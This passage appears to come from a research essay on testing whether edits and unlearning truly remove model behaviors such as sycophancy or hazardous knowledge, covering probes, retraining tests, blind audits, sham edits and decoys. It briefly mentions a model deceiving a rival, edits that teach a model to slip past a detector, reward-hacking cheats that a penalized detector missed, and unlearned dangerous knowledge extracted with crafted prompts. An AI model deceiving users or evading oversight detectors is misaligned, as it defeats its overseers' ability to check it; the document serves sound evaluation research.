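A fresh probe may also learn a different property that happens to match the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), for example, fitted probes for truth on conversations in which a model was honest with an ally, then tested them on conversations with a rival, whom the model sometimes deceived. With one version of the instructions, a frozen probe and a refitted one were both perfect on the ally conversations. On the rival conversations, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one scored 0.080, which means the refitted probe had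 the truth almost exactly backwards.

If a model is always honest, a probe can learn either what is true or what the model will say, because the two always match. Likewise, if an edited model corrects every false statement, a probe trained on it can learn either that the user is wrong or that the model will disagree. But keeping the old probe isn't always safer. On another task in the same study, frozen probes fell to 0.282 while refitted ones reached 1.000.

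Even if the probe reads exactly the intended information, the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to erase information from BERT's final representations, then measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy, although six is a small sample.

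Other properties did seem to matter. Erasing detailed parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56.5%. But Kumar and colleagues found similar losses in classifiers that did not use the erased concept, so the drop is weaker evidence that the model uses parts of speech than the phrase result is that it doesn't use phrase information.

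### Failure with the behavior intact

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. When Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found, a new probe trained on the edited model was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. If a model stores the same fact in two places, a probe may read only one of them, and deleting that one leaves the other.

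Jiang then kept deleting directions until new probes failed or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In one run, 23 deletions lowered a fresh probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model solved the task as well as before. This was the only such case in the main experiments, but it shows that a linear probe can fail while the model's performance is unaffected, possibly because the information survives in a nonlinear form.

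*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that one training objective caused fresh probes to lose accuracy too, and concludes that the information was gone, not just moved. A fresh probe's failure supports this conclusion better than a frozen probe's would, but only for information that probes of that kind can read.

A probe also reads activations, whereas a model's knowledge is stored in its weights. The unlearning method RMU disrupts the activations produced by dangerous prompts. New probes trained on models edited with RMU have low accuracy, but people have still extracted the knowledge with carefully written prompts.

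### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

Fine-tuning is a stronger test than a probe because it can change the model's weights. If a little training brings unlearned knowledge back, the knowledge may never have been removed, or the training may have taught it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to separate these explanations. They define removal by asking what would happen if a fact had been different. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after a complete removal should not be predictably different. Their test has four steps:

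1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on a random four fifths of the facts, called T.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, called V.

Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't tell a model when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If retraining an edited model on the first fact also restores the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

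The study tested three unlearning methods on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using 628 facts for retraining (T) and 157 for testing (V). For facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models had at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on V after both were retrained on T, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

The 88% includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If, with four choices per question, the original model got 75% right and the unlearned one 66%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered 82% of the original's accuracy above chance.

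The result was different for the random birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. In an early version of the paper, retraining seemed to recover these too. After a reviewer asked about repeated names, Deeb and Roger found that some appeared more than once with different birthdays. Once they corrected the data, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after training on T, so those two methods appear to have removed most of the information.

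Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. One of their checks counts against another possible explanation, that random birthdays are too unconnected for retraining on some to bring back others that are still in the model. They deliberately hid birthdays in a model by teaching them to the first half of its layers and unlearning them in the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on T restored it to 83%.

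This result calls for caution about experiments that plant a behavior by fine-tuning and then remove it, because removal may look easier there than it would be for a behavior from the original training. Deeb and Roger also say that passing their test does not guarantee removal. If a model stored each fact in a different place, retraining on T might not reveal V.

Their method would be hard to apply to sycophancy. Training on some flattering replies could make almost any model flatter users in other situations, so T and V would not be independent. The developer would need to show that the edited model becomes sycophantic faster than a similar model that was never sycophantic, and such a model may not exist.

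### What newer unlearning tests add

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that a model's answers can change much more than the information inside it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a new decoder on every layer of unlearned models, using part of the forgotten material, and tested it on the rest. It found that current methods mainly stop the output stage from responding to knowledge that the hidden layers still contain. Splitting the material guards against simple memorization, but if the two parts overlap in content, the decoder could learn some of the held-out answers during training.

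Other studies run the test on a model that never learned the material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) did this with an image classifier that had ten categories. A new linear probe recognized the category to be forgotten 98.2% of the time on the original model and 45.1% on a model retrained without that category. A score of 45% after unlearning would therefore not indicate leftover knowledge, even though it is far above the 10% expected from guessing. Tests of language models have the same problem. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model that had never trained on the part of a standard dataset to be forgotten still answered a considerable number of questions about it correctly.

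Retraining tests need the same baseline, a model trained without the unwanted material. *UNO* (2025) took image generators that had unlearned the unwanted images and generators trained without them, then briefly trained both to produce those images. The unlearned models produced fewer of them than the comparison model did on handwritten digits, but every unlearned model produced more on faces. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) likewise separates recovery due to earlier training from recovery that occurs because the material is easy to learn.

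The choice of retraining data can also determine the result. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on sentences structured like the forgotten text restored almost all of the lost knowledge after about 24 steps, while sentences structured like the test questions had a much weaker effect. If retraining fails to restore the knowledge, the tester may only have picked the wrong sentences.

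*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to models that had almost identical accuracy on the forgotten facts after unlearning. One method consistently left less for retraining to recover than the other, a difference that measuring accuracy only before retraining would have missed.

### Which claims a fresh detector can test

A fresh probe bears most directly on *not represented*, one of the four claims of removal. If the probe succeeds on new data, and does clearly better than it would on a model that never had the information, the claim is false. If it fails, the claim is more plausible, but only for the layers and types of probe that the developer tried.

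Retraining is relevant to whether a behavior is *not elicitable* when the people trying to elicit it can change the weights, as anyone can with a downloadable model. If users can reach the model only through a chat window, quick recovery of the behavior after fine-tuning is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a prompt could bring the behavior back.

A fresh probe provides little evidence about whether sycophancy is *rarer on the test* or *rarer in use*, since a model has to recognize false statements to correct them. A fresh text classifier is more useful because it can learn forms of sycophancy that the old detector missed. But to train one, someone has to label the edited model's replies, and if those replies are a random sample, the labels alone are enough to estimate how common the behavior is.

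## Evaluation designs that can support a claim of removal

The developer in the running example still doesn't know how many of the edited model's replies are sycophantic. The most direct way to find out is to have people read some of them. Other designs test the detector, the edit or the prompts. Each covers only some of the five premises, so a strong claim needs several designs.

### A blind audit sample

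An *audit sample* is a set of the edited model's outputs that readers label independently of the detector. It covers premises 3 and 4 together (that the detector works equally well on the edited model, and that the behavior has not taken a form it misses), because readers count true cases whether or not the detector flags them. Their instructions should define the behavior, for example by asking whether the reply relies on the user's false statement, because a list of familiar forms would lead them to miss the same cases as the detector.

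The readers should not know which model wrote a reply or how the detector scored it. Someone who knows that a reply comes from the edited model may expect an improvement and judge the reply more leniently. The developer can prevent this by shuffling in replies from the pre-edit model. Having the readers relabel some old replies also helps detect a change in labeling standards. If stricter readers had produced the original figure of 40%, part of the fall would be due to more lenient labeling.

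Suppose the developer collects 2,000 replies from the edited model and the detector flags 240 of them, or 12%, as before. Readers label a random 100 of the flagged replies and a random 300 of the others:

| | Share of all replies | Labeled | Real cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Not flagged | 88% | 300 | 57 | 19% |

The estimated prevalence is 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.19, or about 27.5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. This is about 31% lower than the 40% prevalence before the edit. The developer who assumed that the detector's error rates had not changed would have reported a 79% fall.

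The labels also show that the detector's sensitivity has dropped from 0.90 to about 0.39. Out of every 1,000 replies, it now catches 108 true cases and misses 167. Developers who read only the flagged replies would not have noticed this, because 90% of those replies are real cases, almost the same as the 92% before the edit. Most of the evidence of the drop is in the unflagged replies, which developers have the least reason to read.

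At two minutes per reply, 400 labels take one reader about 13 hours. Sampling flagged and unflagged replies separately saves some of this work, but the amount depends on the detector. In this example, a simple random sample would need about 456 labels to be equally precise. If the detector had kept its original accuracy and prevalence had really dropped to 8.2%, the simple random sample would need about 980.

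An audit can miss the remaining cases when they are rare. Even if the 300 unflagged replies had contained no real cases, up to about 1% of all unflagged replies could still be sycophantic. An audit also does not cover prompts outside the test, so it does not settle premise 5.

### Prediction-powered inference

The calculation above is a special case of the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines a few trusted labels with many automatic predictions. To estimate an average, the method takes the average prediction over all the unlabeled examples and subtracts the average prediction error on the labeled ones, a correction called the *rectifier*.

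Suppose readers label 400 randomly chosen replies and find the behavior in 110 of them, while the detector flags 48 of the same replies. On this sample, the detector underestimates the rate by (110 − 48) / 400, or 15.5 percentage points. If it flags 12% of a much larger set of replies, the corrected estimate is 12 + 15.5, or 27.5%.

The 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

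where n is the number of labeled examples and N the number of unlabeled ones. When N is large, the width depends mostly on the first term, so an accurate detector gives a narrow interval. A bad detector makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate. This is the main advantage over the Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates borrowed from the pre-edit model.

The method needs the labeled replies to be a random sample of the edited model's output, and the detector must not have been trained on them. A very bad detector can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. The earlier detector whose sensitivity fell to 0.225 would do this, because its errors vary slightly more than the true labels do. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the standard remedy, multiplying the predictions by a number λ. With λ = 0 the detector has no influence,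 and with λ = 1 the method is unchanged. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable choice guarantees that it is at least as precise as one based on the labels alone. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) develops a version for samples divided into groups, such as flagged and unflagged replies.

All of this assumes that the readers' labels are correct. If the readers miss the same share of real cases before and after the edit, both prevalence estimates will be too low, but the percentage fall will still be right. If they mainly miss tacit agreement, and the edit made tacit agreement more common, they will exaggerate the improvement, as the detector does.

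Having two people label every reply helps only if their errors are independent. Two readers who each miss a random 20% of the real cases will disagree about 32% of them, which is a clear warning, but if both miss the same 20%, they will never disagree about a real case. Model judges can also share errors, as two seemed to in Fiedler's experiment. The developer can check the readers by adding replies whose correct labels are already known, including tacit cases, and counting how many they get right.

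### Known positives

A *known positive* is an output or a model that certainly shows the behavior. Running the detector on known positives after the edit measures its sensitivity, which tests premise 3. This test is especially useful after a successful edit, because an audit sample then contains too few real cases to measure sensitivity well.

For example, the developer could instruct the edited model to flatter the user, or have the user insist on a false statement for several turns. Someone should confirm that each reply is sycophantic, since the model may not follow the instruction. If the detector catches 60 of 100 confirmed cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 0.50 to 0.69. The whole interval is above the 0.30 needed to show that sycophancy became rarer on the test, provided that the elicited cases resemble the ones that remain after the edit.

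Cases elicited by telling a model to flatter may well differ from those left after an edit, because the model will probably flatter openly when told to, while the remaining cases may be tacit. The detector described earlier catches 96% of open agreement and no tacit agreement. If all the elicited cases were open, its measured sensitivity would be 0.96, even if its real sensitivity on the edited model's ordinary replies was 0.32.

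Whole models can also serve as known positives. In *OpenUnlearning* (2025), Dorna, Mekala and colleagues tested 12 measures of whether a model has forgotten facts about fictional authors. They trained 30 small models on data that contained the facts, in formats such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 on similar data without them. The measures distinguished the two groups with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.95. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the expected answer, reached only 0.79, partly because a model can match the parts of an answer that have nothing to do with the fact. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same check to models that process images as well as text.

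*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeated the test with 20 measures and found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.97. The best measure was the paper's own.

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because neither group contained edited models. Truth Ratio, the measure with the highest AUC in Dorna and colleagues' test, compares the probabilities a model gives to correct and incorrect answers. It did much worse in their next test, in which they took models that had apparently forgotten the facts and briefly retrained them on the forgotten material. Measured by Truth Ratio, the knowledge often came back faster than a model that had never seen the material learned it, so the low scores before retraining had probably overstated the removal.

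A more demanding known positive would have the edit's side effects but keep the behavior. If the real edit made replies shorter and plainer, the developer could train another copy of the model on short, plain replies that still accept false statements. A detector that relied on the old style would visibly fail to detect the behavior in this copy. This requires another training run and more training examples, and the developer has to guess which side effects matter.

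*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) includes a known positive in every test item. It asks a system the same question after two versions of a conversation, only one of which contains a request to forget the answer. A system that never stored the answer fails on the version without the request, so it gets no credit for apparently forgetting on the other. A similar test for sycophancy would give the model a true and a false version of the same claim, and a model that refuses everything would fail on the true one.

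### Sham edits

A *sham edit* is about as large as the real edit but is not aimed at the behavior. It shows how much the detector's score falls just because someone changed the model, which is another test of premise 3. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*:

chance of a large drop if the edit removed the behavior / chance of a large drop if it did not

Multiplying the odds of removal before seeing the drop by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

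Suppose a developer makes 20 sham edits and confirms with small audits that sycophancy is still about as common as before, and that a real removal would produce a drop of at least 27 points 80% of the time. If 8 of the 20 sham edits also produce such a drop, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.40, or 2. Someone who started with even odds should then put the probability that the edit worked at 67%. If only one sham edit produces such a drop, the ratio is 16 and the probability is 94%.

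Running only a few sham edits doesn't help much. If none of three produces a large drop, the true chance that a sham edit produces one could still be as high as 63%, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as 1.3. If none of 20 does, the upper limit on that chance is about 14%, and the ratio is at least 5.7. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns that when experiments delete random directions from a model's activations, results vary so much from one random choice to the next that a single comparison can be misleading.

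*Amnesic Probing*, described earlier, used such random deletions as a control. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of that work with three erasure methods. They erased information about grammatical dependencies from BERT, then measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before the erasure, BERT's accuracy was 94.1%.

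| Erasure method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after targeted deletion | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The drop from 94.1% to 8.7% is weak evidence that BERT uses the information, because deleting the same number of random directions caused an even larger drop. The much smaller drops in the other two rows are better evidence, because random deletion had almost no effect there.

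### Choosing a hard enough sham

Adding random noise to the weights is the easiest sham edit to make, but it is often too weak. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) changed up to 1,000 facts in language models and studied the effect on unedited facts. One measure was how strongly a model preferred the answer in a document to the answer it remembered. After 1,000 edits with a gentle form of fine-tuning, the spread of this preference across facts had shrunk by 36%, while noise of the same size shrank it by about 2%.

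Anand also tried a harder control, which ran the same editing procedure but trained each fact toward another fact's answer. After 100 edits with more aggressive fine-tuning, this control shrank the spread about as much as the real edits did (the ratios of new spread to old were 0.45 and 0.49). Anand therefore treated that shrinkage as an artifact of fine-tuning.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) found something similar in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether models' explanations use the cues that influenced their answers. In one model, changing the activations along a direction fitted to the cues had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which cue the model had seen.

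A scrambled sham edit for sycophancy could use the same prompts, number of examples and style of reply as the real edit. The preferred reply would correct the user in a random half of the examples and agree with the user in the other half. If the detection rate still falls, the likely cause is the style of the replies or the training itself.

The developer should also measure the actual size of each edit, because Eftekharizadeh found that directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses random controls that delete as many dimensions as the real edits but may change the activations by a different amount.

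Sham edits can also be too destructive. In Anand's study, the scrambled version ruined the model at 1,000 edits, so it no longer helped to interpret the real edits. One real edit wrecked a Mistral model, and so did noise of the same size.

Even a well-matched set of sham edits probably underestimates how often the detector would wrongly indicate that a failed removal had worked. A failed removal at least changes features related to the behavior, and the detector relies on many of those features. Sham edits can therefore undermine a claim of removal more easily than they can establish one. They also take a lot of compute, since each one requires a training run.

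### Decoys for a planted secret

A decoy applies the same idea to the test material. The developer also scores material that resembles the target behavior but lacks its defining feature, and checks whether that score changes too.

In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, presented at ICML 2026, Fan, Zhuang and Li recommend decoys for tests of whether a model has memorized a secret. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 40 secret codes, each inside a fixed sentence, then fine-tuned it on data without the codes. Their "probe" was a score, not a classifier. It measured how unlikely the first 20 tokens of the sentence were under the model, on average, so a fall in the score suggests better recall.

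This score disagreed with more direct measures in three cases:

- In one, it hardly moved, but the share of codes that the model reproduced exactly fell from 100% to 88%. The damage was in the last token of the code, which lay outside the 20 tokens.
- In another, the score rose, which looked like forgetting, although the model still reproduced every code. About 99% of the change was in the ordinary words before the code.
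- The last case involved codes that the model had barely learned and never reproduced. The score fell, which could mean that the model was starting to recall them or just that it had become more used to the format.

Decoys could separate the two explanations in the last case. Fan and colleagues suggest scoring a shuffled code, a wrong code, and the format without a code. If these become more likely by the same amount as the true code, the change is not specific to the secret. They ran this test only on two smaller models, where the true codes were far more likely than any decoy. This shows that decoys can work, but the original case remains unresolved because the model that raised the question was not tested.

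The second case also shows why noise is a weak control. Noise edits matched in size to the fine-tuning changed the score by at most about 0.00001, while fine-tuning on safety data changed it by 0.015. A developer who used only noise as a control would have concluded that the change was meaningful.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) extends the use of decoys by ranking a planted four-digit code against all other four-digit codes. If an edit makes every code less likely, the true code keeps its rank, which shows that the model still favors it. The experiments also include a model fine-tuned without planted codes.

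For sycophancy, honest agreement is a natural decoy. The developer can pair replies such as "Yes, that's right" with true and false statements and run both sets through the edited model. If a probe's scores fall as much for agreement with true statements as for agreement with false ones, the fall is not specific to sycophancy.

### Several methods and several behaviors

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske argued that a score always reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, they proposed measuring several traits with several methods. Scores for the same trait should be similar across methods (convergent validation), and scores for different traits should not be similar just because they come from the same method (discriminant validation).

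Campbell and Fiske compared correlations across people. A developer with only two models can compare changes in scores instead. Independent methods should all show a fall in the targeted behavior, and scores for other behaviors should stay about the same. This invented table gives the percentage of replies with each behavior before and after an edit against sycophancy:

| Method | Sycophancy | Made-up facts | Needless refusals |
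|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model probe | 39 → 12 | 22 → 9 | 18 → 7 |
| Text classifier built from another model | 37 → 29 | 20 → 19 | 9 → 10 |
| Blind readers | 40 → 28 | 21 → 20 | 8 → 8 |

In the first column, all three methods show less sycophancy, so the edit probably did reduce it. But the probe shows a fall of 69%, compared with 30% for the readers, because the edit seems to have lowered the probes' scores in general. In the first row, the probes' scores also fell by about 60% for two behaviors the edit did not target, and neither of the other methods confirms those falls. A developer who looked only at the top left cell would have reported more than twice the real improvement.

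This design tests premises 3 and 4. Its main drawback is the work of building detectors and collecting labels for behaviors that nobody wanted to change. The design can fail if the edit actually changes an untargeted behavior. For example, training a model to correct users might also make it invent fewer facts. The developer should therefore write down in advance which behaviors should not change. The design can also fail if the methods are not independent, for example if two detectors learned from the same labels.

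Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish texts a model had memorized from paraphrases it had not. In a small test model, five published unlearning methods left the probe's accuracy at 100%, although these methods are designed to stop a model from reciting memorized text.

As a discriminant check, they also trained the same kind of probe to distinguish two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorized. It reached an accuracy of about 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral 7B in the middle layers, so much of a probe's apparent success at detecting memorization in those layers came from telling texts apart. Averaged across layers, accuracy on memorized texts was 0.19 to 0.35 higher in the three models they compared.

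When Rupa and Andy trained a model against a probe, the accuracy of a new probe sometimes fell well below 50%. They warn against reading this as thorough erasure, because reversing the answers of a probe that is wrong 95% of the time makes it right 95% of the time. They recommend reporting the larger of accuracy and one minus accuracy, and comparing it with the same figure for shuffled labels.

Disagreement between methods does not by itself show which one is right. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, gave a model the first six tokens of each memorized phrase. Before unlearning, the model completed 100% of the phrases in its answers, and afterward it completed 60%. But when they gave the unlearned model the correct text before each token, its first choice for the next token was still right at least 90%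 of the time. They had no comparison with shuffled phrases or the wrong authors, so they do not treat the 90% as evidence that the knowledge survived. Some of the tokens may have been easy to guess.

### Held-out detectors and new prompts

A held-out detector tests premise 4 when the edit may have taught the model to avoid one particular detector. In the programming experiment, a detector left out of the penalty caught most of the cheats that the penalty's detector had missed. Building a second detector takes little work if labels already exist, but those labels limit what it can find. Once a developer uses the second detector's score to choose between edits, that detector is no longer held out.

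New prompts test premise 5. They should differ from the old ones in the ways real use does, such as topic, length and how directly the user states a belief. New prompts from the same templates are a much weaker test. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* holds out whole groups of instructions and uses separate data for making an edit, fitting the probe and running the final test.

Templates also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 1,000 conversations come from 20 templates with 50 conversations each, and the results within a template correlate at 0.1. They contain about as much information as 170 independent conversations (1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1)). Adding templates would help more than adding conversations to the existing ones. But no set of prompts can include everything users will send, so the developer should repeat the audit on real conversations after release, if privacy rules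 allow it.

### Reference models

Zero correct answers is not always the right target for a removal, because a model that never saw the unwanted material can still guess some of them. On Dorna and colleagues' scale, where a higher score means less knowledge, such a reference model scored 0.31, while a model edited with the GradDiff method scored 0.97. They call this over-unlearning, and it makes the edited model behave so differently from the reference model that an outsider could detect the removal. GradDiff ranked first of eight methods on this scale, but last when they combined this score with measures of privacy and usefulness.

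Lee, Kim and Jo use a reference model to scale their measure of removal. They copy activations from the edited model into the original one and record how much this lowers the probability the original assigns to the supposedly forgotten answer. They then copy activations from the reference model to find the drop expected after complete removal. Dividing the first drop by the second gives a score from 0 (nothing removed) to 1 (removed as thoroughly as in the reference model). As a check, they scored models trained without 10% or 50% of the material and got about 0.15 and 0.50 at the smallest model size tested.

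Training a reference model from scratch is usually too expensive for a large language model, and outside auditors rarely have the training data. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli used statistics about a model's confidence, without a reference model, to classify facts as retained, forgotten or never learned. Their F1 scores (which combine precision and sensitivity), averaged over the three classes, were 0.28 to 0.33. These scores beat the official baseline, but random guessing among three equally common classes would also score about 0.33.

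A reference model may not exist for sycophancy, but the same model prompted without the user's opinion can partly substitute for one. Eftekharizadeh compared how often models chose a wrong answer with and without a sentence saying that an expert favored it. Without the sentence, they chose it about 22% of the time, and adding the sentence raised this by 64 to 68 percentage points. A developer could also ask each question neutrally and count how often the model makes the same mistake. If the edited model accepts a user's false statements 27.5% of the time but makes the same mistakes 10% of the time when nobody suggests them, the user's influence accounts for about 17.5 percentage points.

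### Fixing the rules in advance

The developer should choose the detector's threshold, the main measure and how large a fall counts as success before seeing any results from the edited model. As Parekh and Goyal's comparison showed, the threshold alone can greatly change the size of a reported fall. Fixing these choices in advance prevents the developer from picking the ones that give the most flattering result. This protects the evidence for every premise, although it does not test any particular one.

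Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets, one for developing the methods, one for settling the remaining choices and one for a single final test. Methods could change during development, but a method that failed the final test could not be replaced. One model passed the final test on one measure, but the edits being compared turned out to differ in size. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this problem, and did not change the criterion afterwards.

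This has almost no drawbacks, except that the developer may get stuck with a poor choice. If the agreed threshold is useless on the edited model, the developer can report the planned result first, then a second analysis labeled as unplanned. Eftekharizadeh stresses that a failed test shows only that the experiment did not establish the claim, which may still be true.

### What to report

Each row adds to the ones above it, except that the last two do not depend on each other.

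| Claim | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| The detector flags less | Detection rates with intervals, the threshold and when the developer chose it, and every use of the detector in making or selecting the edit |
| Rarer on the test | A blind audit of flagged and unflagged replies, with sample sizes, estimated prevalence and its interval, and who labeled them; results for sham edits, if any |
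| Rarer in use | Where the new prompts came from and how many templates they cover; an audit on those prompts; results from held-out detectors and for untargeted behaviors |
| Not elicitable | Who tried to elicit the behavior, how, and how often; the upper bound on remaining cases at the measured sensitivity; retraining results if users can change the weights |
| Not represented | Results from fresh detectors on new data, for each layer and type of detector; a comparison with a reference model, or a statement that none exists |
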